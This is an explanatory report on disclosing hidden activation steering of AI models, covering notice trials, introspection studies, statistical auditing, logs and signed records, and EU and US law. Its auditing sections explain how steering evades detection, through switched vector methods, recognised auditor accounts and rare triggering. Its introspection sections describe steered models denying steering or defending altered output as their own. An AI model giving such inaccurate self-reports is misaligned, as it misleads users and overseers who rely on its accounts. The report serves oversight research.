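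People might also take the absence of a notice as a guarantee that an answer is correct, so the trial needs the two unsteered answers with ordinary mistakes.

The study would also need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one Salvi and colleagues observed, from 61.2% to 55.5%, researchers would need about 1,170 people in each group, nearly three times as many as that study had. Seven groups would require about 8,200 people. Slightly fewer might be enough because each person judges several stories, but one person's verdicts are related, which limits how much the sample could shrink. For the unaffected answers, the researchers should state beforehand how large a fall in trust they would tolerate, perhaps 2 points, and claim that the notice is harmless only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

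A single session can't show whether people stop reading the notices over time, as doctors do with frequent drug alerts. A developer could study this by repeating the trial for a month with volunteers who use its real product, and checking whether they still press the button in the fourth week.

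## Whether hidden steering can be detected

A developer that promises a notice on every steered answer also implies that answers without one were not steered. The developer could break that promise deliberately or through a software fault, and the user would see an ordinary answer. The value of the promise therefore depends on whether anyone could detect a missing notice. To check for missing notices, users can ask the model whether it was steered, outsiders can compare its answers statistically, and the developer can let others inspect its records.

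### Asking the model

Researchers test whether a model can report steering with a method called concept injection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the version that Anthropic first reported in 2025:

1. Build a steering vector for a concept, such as "all caps", from contrasting texts.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations.
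3. Add the vector in some trials and leave the others alone.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Count the hits (steered trials in which the model reports an injection) and the false alarms (unsteered trials in which it does the same).

The false alarms matter because a model that always answered "yes" would score a hit in every steered trial.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models Lindsey tested, detecting and naming the injected concept about 20% of the time when he chose a suitable layer and strength. In the all-caps example, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything about loudness or shouting, so it could not have inferred this from its own answer. Lindsey counts only reports of this kind as introspection. Other reports would not help a user much, since she can see for herself when an answer is strangely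 flattering.

Lindsey calls models' ability to detect steering "highly unreliable", and at a hit rate of 20%, a model's denial is very weak evidence that it wasn't steered. Suppose a developer steers 100 of 200 answers, and the model detects 20% of the steering and never raises a false alarm. It reports steering 20 times and denies it 180 times, and 80 of those denials (44%) are wrong. A user who knew that half the answers were steered would therefore lower their estimate of the chance of steering only from 50% to 44% after a denial.

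Steering can also change how a model explains its own words. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he had also added a "bread" vector to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. A model steered towards praise might likewise defend an inflated review as its own judgment.

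#### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table leaves out incoherent answers and averages over several steering strengths.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
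| Reported an injection, worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

By the rule of three, the true false alarm rates could still be as high as 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

The models reported an injection far more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about three-quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. In a further experiment, inserting the right word into the conversation beforehand improved naming more than detection at every layer, which fits the idea that the two abilities are separate. If the same is true of behaviours such as flattery, a model might correctly report that something had changed without identifying the change as steering towards flattery.

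Steering can also make a model answer "yes" to absurd questions. At one layer and strength, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model as often as into itself. At some layers, however, it answered "yes" clearly more often when asked about an injection into itself than to any of these control questions, so Lederman and Mahowald think some detection is genuine.

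Prompt wording makes a large difference to whether a model reports steering. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied injections in its answers even though its activations contained clear signs of them. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. Lederman and Mahowald likewise found that in trials where their models answered "no", the middle layers had often given much more weight to "yes" than in unsteered trials, until the last layers suppressed it. Someone with access to the activations could monitor that signal, but a chat user sees only the "no", and the developer writes the system prompt, which can affect that answer.

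In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research in December and reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves, regardless of what is happening in their activations. He doesn't rule out introspection, and notes that outsiders can't directly test the most plausible candidates, the leading companies' own models. He thinks it is now up to researchers inside those companies to show that their models are different.

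#### Training a model to report steering

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to detect injected steering vectors. They used vectors for 500 concepts, and mixed in random vectors and unsteered prompts so that the models wouldn't learn to report an injection every time. They tested the models on 121 new concepts. Before training, the models had detected between 0% and 8.1% of injections. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and named the right concept 71.2% of the time, while the worst, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven raised a false alarm in the main test, but Gemma 2 9B had a false alarm rate of 4% to 6% in a separate test of injections at different positions in the prompt.

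Detection depended heavily on strength. Gemma caught none of the injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. Rivera and Africa explain this by comparing the size of the push with the activation's ordinary variation from prompt to prompt. For an activation with two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the signal is

S = a × √(v₁²/σ₁² + v₂²/σ₂²),

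where a is the steering strength and v₁ and v₂ are the two numbers in the vector. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and standard deviations of 1 and 2, S is 0.72a. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best possible detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches 18% of injections at strength 1, 42% at strength 2 and 97.5% at strength 5. Gentle steering can therefore go undetected even by a good detector.

The training also didn't carry over to every kind of vector. Gemma had been trained on difference vectors like those of Panickssery and colleagues, and it detected about 90% or more of the vectors from several methods that produce similar directions. It detected only 1% of the vectors from principal component analysis and 3% of those from independent component analysis, two methods that produce quite different directions, although the vectors were just as long. A developer that wanted to avoid detection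 could switch to one of these methods if the new vector still changed the model's behaviour as intended.

The training badly degraded some models. Gemma's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13%. The Qwen models lost less, but even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, compared with 1% before. Rivera and Africa recovered much of Gemma's ability by applying the training at 70% strength, but detection then fell to 77%.

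Being able to report steering did not help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often after the training. Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models write nonsense, while the trained models still gave fluent wrong answers.

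For steering as rare as Fable 5's first hidden safeguard, most reports from even an excellent detector would be false alarms. If 300 in a million answers were steered, a model that caught 95.5% of them but also flagged 5% of the unsteered answers would be right in only about 1 in 175 of its reports.

A model's statement that it is not being steered is almost no evidence that this is true, because the developer trained the model, writes its system prompt and chooses the steering vector, and so could get a steered model to say the same thing. A statement that it is being steered is slightly more informative, because the developer has less reason to want the model to say it, but it is only a reason to ask the developer.

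### Comparing answers from outside

Outsiders can also test the model's answers instead of relying on what it says about itself. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects many answers from each, and measures how much the two sets differ. Two sets from the same model also differ a little by chance. A common way to allow for this is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and measure the difference again, thousands of times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the differences between the random sets, the auditor concludes that the original sets probably came from different sources.

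Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch sellers who advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a test of "shadow APIs", which claim to offer access to well-known models. The answers that one shadow API sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions. According to the same study, passing such a test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the result covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

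Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for hidden steering in a commercial model, and steering would be harder to catch in several ways.

The auditor needs an unsteered copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can run an open model, and a reseller's answers can be compared with the developer's. But when the developer of a closed model is under suspicion, its own service is usually the only source of answers. Vetted partners with access to Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, would have been better able than most to detect steering in Fable 5, unless the hidden safeguard was also active on their copy.

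Honest services also differ in their settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is), the default system prompt and much else, usually without documenting it. An auditor who compares a service with a single reference copy may mistake these choices for substitution, but a test that allows for them may miss steering. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit designed to detect substitution, which flagged a different base model 78% of the time and, as intended, a small change of temperature only 8% of the time. Steering keeps the same base model, so such an audit might miss a mild version, just as it usually missed the small temperature change. It did detect some changes within one model, flagging a large change in reasoning effort 61% of the time.

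*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists two ways a dishonest provider can evade auditors: recognising test questions and answering them with the real model, or randomly mixing answers from the real model and a substitute. A safeguard that steers only flagged requests creates the same difficulties for auditors without any intent to deceive, because ordinary test questions don't trigger it and most answers are unaltered.

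#### Why random sampling fails

Suppose that steering affects 0.03% of requests. An auditor who sends 1,000 typical requests has a 26% chance (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰) of sending at least one that the developer steers. To have a 95% chance, she would need to send about 10,000.

An auditor also can't detect steering just because her sample includes one steered answer. In the earlier hypothetical case, the safeguard lowered the rate of correct answers from 60% to 50% on the requests it affected. If it affects only a share s of the auditor's prompts, her average falls by 10s percentage points. The number of answers needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse of its square, so halving s roughly quadruples the number she needs. The table gives the number of graded answers she would need from each of the service and an unsteered copy for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

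| Share of prompts affected | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (typical traffic) | About 4 billion |
| 1% | 3.8 million |
| 10% | 38,000 |
| 30% | 4,200 |
| 100% | 400 |

An auditor has no realistic chance of detecting hidden steering from a random sample of traffic, but she could finish testing in a few days if she knew which requests to send. She can learn which subjects to test from a developer's policy statement. The first system card for Fable 5, for example, named pretraining pipelines and chip design, so she could have written several hundred questions on those subjects. If a developer doesn't disclose which requests it alters, outsiders have to guess the subject or sample at random.

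A user who has no unsteered copy of the model for comparison could test for steering by asking questions in pairs. One might ask why a program for training a frontier model runs slowly on several hundred chips, and the other might describe the same fault in a weather simulation. Worse answers to the first version would suggest steering but wouldn't prove it, because the model may know more about weather simulations, and prompt modification could produce the same gap. The user could strengthen the case by repeating the test after the developer announces a change to its safeguards, or from accounts with different permissions.

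If the developer attaches notices, the auditor should set aside the answers with notices and test the rest. A difference in the remaining answers would suggest that some steered answers lack notices.

### What a developer could provide

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users and outside auditors typically see only the finished service and do not control its internal logging. The developer can remove most of these difficulties by letting someone see more than the finished service.

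#### Intervention logs

An intervention log records each time the software altered an answer. For steering, an entry might contain the time, the model version, the classifier's decision, and the vector and its strength. The records Anthropic sends to API customers cover only fallback. No developer appears to publish a steering log, although some may keep one internally or share it with large customers.

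With a log, an auditor doesn't have to search for rare cases. She can take 400 logged requests, have the developer rerun each without the vector, and measure how steering changed the answers. Checking that the log is complete is harder. She would have to sample answers at random from those not logged as steered and rerun them on a clean copy of the model with the same random choices. If 10,000 answers match, then by the rule of three the rate of unlogged changes is probably no more than 0.03%, which is as large as the entire share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect. Concentrating on unlogged requests that resemble the safeguard's target would be more efficient.

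Large services don't always produce identical text twice, even with the same random choices, because tiny rounding differences can change a word. The auditor would need a way to tell mismatches caused by rounding from those caused by steering. She would also be reading customers' private requests, so the developer would need the customers' permission or a way to remove identifying details. Using her own test requests would avoid the privacy problem, but a dishonest developer could recognise her account and leave it unsteered.

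#### Signed records

A developer could attach a signed record to every answer. The software would compute a short fingerprint of the text, add a statement such as "no steering applied", and sign both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the developer made the statement and that nobody has changed it or the answer since. A business that builds on the API could pass the record to its customers.

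A developer can sign a false statement, but the signature gives users evidence that the developer can't later deny or edit. If an employee or auditor then discovers steering that the records omit, users can prove what the developer told them.

Some computer chips can also sign a fingerprint of the program they are running. If an independent reviewer had checked a program and found no steering code in it, users could use the signed fingerprint to confirm that this program produced their answers. The developer would have to show the reviewer the code and repeat the review after every update. No developer appears to offer either kind of record for steering.

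#### Access for auditors

An auditor inside the company could inspect the steering software, compare it with the logs and run the model with and without each vector. She could keep those details confidential and publish only whether the notices were complete. But her work would depend on the developer showing her the system that customers use, and on being free to publish a bad result.

Such access may be starting to exist. In December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* mentioned OpenAI's announcement that it was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". There is no sign yet that their access includes records of steering. Access after a model's release will be very important, because a developer can start steering the model at any time without changing the weights that the evaluators tested.

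## What the law requires developers to tell users

None of the main laws on AI and consumer protection in the European Union and the United States expressly requires a developer to tell users that it steered an answer. Some require related disclosures, and others penalise a failure to disclose in certain circumstances. The table shows how each law would probably apply to steering. Courts have hardly begun to apply these laws to language models, so most entries are interpretations of the laws' text.

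| Law | Feature warning | Policy statement | Per-response notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | No | No | No, only that the user is dealing with AI |
| AI Act, Article 13 | To businesses using high-risk systems, if steering affects accuracy or risk | The same | No |
| AI Act, Article 53 | To companies building on the model, if steering limits what it can do | The same | No |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans some harmful steering, with or without disclosure | The same | The same |
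| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | No | No | For posts on platforms, but probably not for chatbot answers |
| US and EU consumer law | If the fact is material | If the fact is material | Perhaps, if users can't easily find the policy |
| EU product liability | A missing safety warning can help to make a product defective | The same | The same |
| California's SB 53 | No | Perhaps, as a general restriction on use | No |

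### Transparency under the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. It applies to developers who offer their systems in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page). A chatbot that introduces itself as AI meets this duty whether or not anyone is steering it. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

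Providers must also mark AI output as "artificially generated or manipulated" in a form that software can read. "Manipulated" here refers to content that an AI system has altered, such as a retouched photograph. It does not cover steering, so steered and unsteered answers would carry the same mark.

Article 50 is more useful as a guide to what a good notice looks like. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, the Commission rejects three kinds of disclosure when a provider relies on them alone:

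- A statement that appears only in terms and conditions or documentation. Anthropic's original policy statement on Fable 5, in section 1.5 of the system card, was of this kind.
- A general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". "Our models may be steered" is just as vague.
- A technical description that doesn't explain what the technology means for the user. "We added a vector at layer 20" would have this fault.

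The Commission also warns of "banner blindness" and thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. It expects reminders where the risk of misleading people is greater, such as in financial or health advice. A developer that steers every answer in the same way could follow this advice with almost no changes.

#### Instructions for high-risk systems

Article 13 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the duties for these systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

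According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers' instructions for deployers must include the system's tested accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must also list any changes to the system that the provider planned when it first assessed the system's compliance.

Suppose a recruitment tool ranks 90% of test applications correctly without steering and 84% when the provider steers it to write shorter explanations. If employers can switch the steering on, the provider has to tell them that it lowers accuracy. But if the steering is always on, the provider could probably report 84% and never mention steering, because the duty concerns how well the system works. Either way, the instructions go to the employer, and Article 13 gives the job applicant no right to see them.

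#### Information for companies that build on a model

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models such as Fable 5. Its duties took effect on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). According to EUbusiness, the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page requires a model's provider to give companies that build on the model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and to keep that information up to date. The minimum list, in the Commission's *Annex XII*, includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and number of parameters, but does not mention changes to the model's activations.

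A company selling a programming assistant built on Fable 5 could argue that deliberately weakened answers about training infrastructure are a limitation it needed to know about. Anthropic could reply that its system card disclosed the limitation, or that the classifier and the steering were part of its service, not the model. The first reply is stronger. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, which might justify withholding the method and strength of the steering, but probably not the fact that some answers are weaker.

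Providers must also keep records of testing and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The Office could therefore ask about matters that users can't check, such as the reasoning failures in Anthropic's early prototypes. Providers of open models are exempt from both duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### When steering itself is illegal

Article 5 bans certain manipulative and deceptive uses of AI. The German regulator's page, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, dates the ban to 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission sets out four conditions, all of which must be met:

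1. Someone puts an AI system on the market or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently, or are meant to do so.
4. The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

If a researcher gets a secretly weakened answer and abandons a good idea, her case might meet the ban's first three conditions. She could argue that the developer passed off a deliberately poor answer as the model's best answer. But a wasted week is unlikely to count as significant harm, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are high.

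A bank that steered its chatbot towards a bad pension fund would be at greater legal risk. The experiment by Greubel and colleagues suggests that many customers would follow its advice, and the harm to their retirement savings could be significant. A notice wouldn't necessarily make this legal, because the ban also covers techniques that people can't resist even when they know about them.

The ban is harder to apply to small shifts in opinion. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* reports on a study led by the Oxford Internet Institute, in which language models rewrote people's posts on contested topics. The models changed the posts' positions even when told to keep the meaning. In simulated social networks, these small changes added up to wider shifts in opinion. According to the report, neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services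 Act directly addresses this kind of influence. The study tested rewriting and prompts, but the same legal gap would apply to a steering vector that slightly biased each answer.

### Reasons for restrictions on platforms

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms and other services that store users' content. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* examines how it applies to shadow banning, where a platform penalises a user in a way the user can't detect. Users will probably notice if a post disappears, but if the platform shows it to fewer people, they may think that nobody liked it.

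Article 17, which has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024, requires a service to explain itself when it removes, demotes or otherwise restricts a user's content because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The service must give that user "a clear and specific statement of reasons", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it.

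The first Fable 5 safeguard resembled shadow banning closely, because users couldn't see when it affected them. A notice modelled on Article 17 might read:

> We steered this answer to be less detailed. Our software classified your request as chip design, which section 1.5 of our policy restricts. No person reviewed this decision. You can ask for a review here.

The duty to give reasons also has an exception for people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk, since an explanation from the platform would help spammers improve their methods. Lawmakers could similarly let developers withhold notice from accounts that try to map a classifier by probing it with thousands of slightly altered requests, while still requiring notice for everyone else.

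Article 17 probably doesn't cover chatbot answers. It applies when a hosting service, meaning one that stores information users provide, restricts that information. A chatbot company may store a user's question, but weakening the answer doesn't restrict the question, and the user didn't provide the answer. The article could apply if the company also runs a public gallery where users publish their own chatbots and secretly demotes one in the rankings. Some chatbots with web search might count as search engines under other parts of the Act, but that alone wouldn't bring them under Article 17.

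In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court enforced the rule against the platform X. It ruled for Danny Mekić, a researcher who paid for a premium account and found that X had limited his account's visibility. The court held that X had failed to give him a proper statement of reasons. It also refused to let X rely on a contract term that allowed it to restrict paid services whenever it liked. The second finding may matter more to AI developers, because it rested on the EU's rules against unfair contract terms, which also protect consumers who pay for a chatbot.

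### Omissions under consumer law

Consumer law applies to almost anything a business sells, so it can cover a chatbot whether or not it counts as a platform or a high-risk system. A seller can break this law by leaving out a material fact, meaning roughly one that would affect what the customer does.

#### The American test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair practices that applies to most businesses selling in the United States. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The FTC generally presumes that facts about cost, safety or a product's central characteristics are material. When a practice affects a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

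A student might pay for Fable 5, which Anthropic sold on its ability, to help her train small language models. Had she known that it might deliberately give her worse answers, she could have taken those questions to another company. That fact is very likely material to her, but probably not to someone writing a shopping site, whose requests the safeguard would almost never affect. Anthropic's 0.03% estimate is a weaker defence than it looks because it averages over both kinds of user.

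The FTC also distinguishes a half-truth from simple silence. International Harvester had not told farmers plainly that some of its tractors could spray hot fuel if someone loosened the fuel cap. The fuel caused severe burns and at least one death. In 1984, the FTC decided that the company's silence was unfair but not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC issued no order because the company had already begun to warn owners.

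Anthropic's launch post looks more like a half-truth, because its promise to tell users about some safeguards implied that none were hidden. The unfairness argument is less certain. Users can't avoid a change they can't see, but Anthropic could point to the benefit of slowing dangerous development, and the harm to each user might be small. mkotlikov claims in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that Anthropic charged full price for weakened answers. If that is true and the safeguard had stayed in place, a company that spent $1 million a year on the model and had 3% of its requests affected would have paid about $30,000 a year for weakened answers.

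#### The European test

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has applied since 2007, bans misleading omissions. Under Article 7, a trader may not leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change a purchasing decision, such as whether to buy or to keep paying. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission.

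In law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant. This standard is not a statistical test, as the European Commission explains in its guidelines on manipulation, so regulators don't have to show that a given percentage of people were misled. Even accurate information can mislead if the trader presents it badly.

The student would have much the same case as in the United States if she is training models for her own interest, because the directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mainly from a small number of organisations, which would have to rely on their contracts or on national rules for dealings between businesses.

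#### The reply that the policy was published

Anthropic's best defence is that it disclosed the hidden safeguards on the day of release, in the system card passage that Willison quoted. A customer who read it could take the safeguards into account when deciding whether to buy, and deception law mostly covers that decision. Anthropic's terms also prohibited using Claude to build competing models, so some affected customers had no right to the help they wanted.

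This is a good answer to a rival AI laboratory, whose staff read system cards closely. It is a weaker answer to the student, who was more likely to read the launch post than the system card. The FTC holds that fine print often fails to correct a misleading claim made prominently elsewhere. The argument about the terms doesn't work against people whose permitted work the classifier flagged by mistake.

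Another EU law, the 2019 directive on digital content and services, has stricter requirements for consumer contracts. A digital service must normally perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect. A trader may supply something worse in a particular respect only if it specifically told the consumer about this before the contract and the consumer expressly and separately agreed. A developer could dispute that a model's performance on such requests falls short of what consumers can reasonably expect, but if it does, a sentence in a system card would satisfy neither condition.

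If Anthropic had put the policy in the launch post and on the payment page, most of these claims would fail. Consumer law therefore gives developers a strong reason to publish clear policy statements but a much weaker reason to attach a notice to each answer.

#### Rulings and complaints so far

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on hidden steering or issued guidance on it, though a complaint could have gone unnoticed. Customers have objected to hidden changes, however. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic received many complaints earlier in the year after quietly changing its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that developers said made it worse.

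The nearest precedent is a French case against Apple. In 2017 Apple admitted that software updates slowed some older iPhones, which it said kept worn batteries from shutting the phones down. France's consumer protection authority found that Apple had not told owners the updates could do this, and treated the silence as a misleading omission. Apple agreed in 2020 to pay €25 million. Its technical reason for slowing the phones didn't excuse the omission, and the information would have been useful to owners, who could have replaced the battery instead of the phone. An AI developer with a sound safety reason for weakening its model's answers could face the same finding. It could argue that its case differs because it had published its policy and far fewer of its customers were affected.

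### Liability for a missing warning

Product liability law lets people claim compensation when a defective product injures them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, but it only covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so claims about that release would fall under the 1985 directive. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive applies to software.

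A product is defective under the new directive if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and how the manufacturer presented it, including its labels and instructions. For example, a developer might steer a health chatbot to be brief, know from testing that the steering makes it omit warnings about drug doses, and tell nobody. If a patient then takes too much of a drug and falls ill, the developer's failure to warn users about the steering would support her claim.

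Publishing the warning wouldn't be a complete defence. The directive's preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that manufacturers can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. In consumer law, by contrast, a clear disclosure is often enough. A developer that knows its steering removes dose warnings should therefore fix the steering rather than only disclose the problem.

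The developer also remains responsible for changes under its control after release, so it couldn't avoid liability by adding the vector in a later update. Courts can order it to disclose relevant evidence, and presume the product was defective if it refuses. Either side could use a log of steered answers as evidence.

The largest uncertainty is whether a chatbot's answer counts as part of the product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was hurt after an Austrian newspaper column mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's answers. The patient could reply that she is complaining about software that produces unsafe answers because of how the developer altered it. An American judge accepted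 a similar distinction in May 2025, when she let a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed over defects in the design of its app, as opposed to the ideas in its output.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a company's lost research time or the money a writer wastes on printing after false praise. Most of the harm from Fable 5's hidden safeguard would so have fallen outside the directive even if it had applied at the time.

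### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes its intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and a framework explaining how they manage such risks. These larger developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

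The law's wording on restrictions comes closest to covering steering. A rule that makes the model answer questions about chip design less well is arguably a restriction on use, in which case the developer must publish a policy statement. But the wording could refer only to what customers may not do, as in an ordinary acceptable use policy. On either reading, a developer that published section 1.5 of the original Fable 5 card would probably have complied, because the law doesn't require developers to notify the person affected.

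The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. A developer could break that rule if it tested its model with a safety vector switched on, published the reassuring results, and then switched the vector off for customers. Secretly steering the model to flatter people wouldn't break the rule, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
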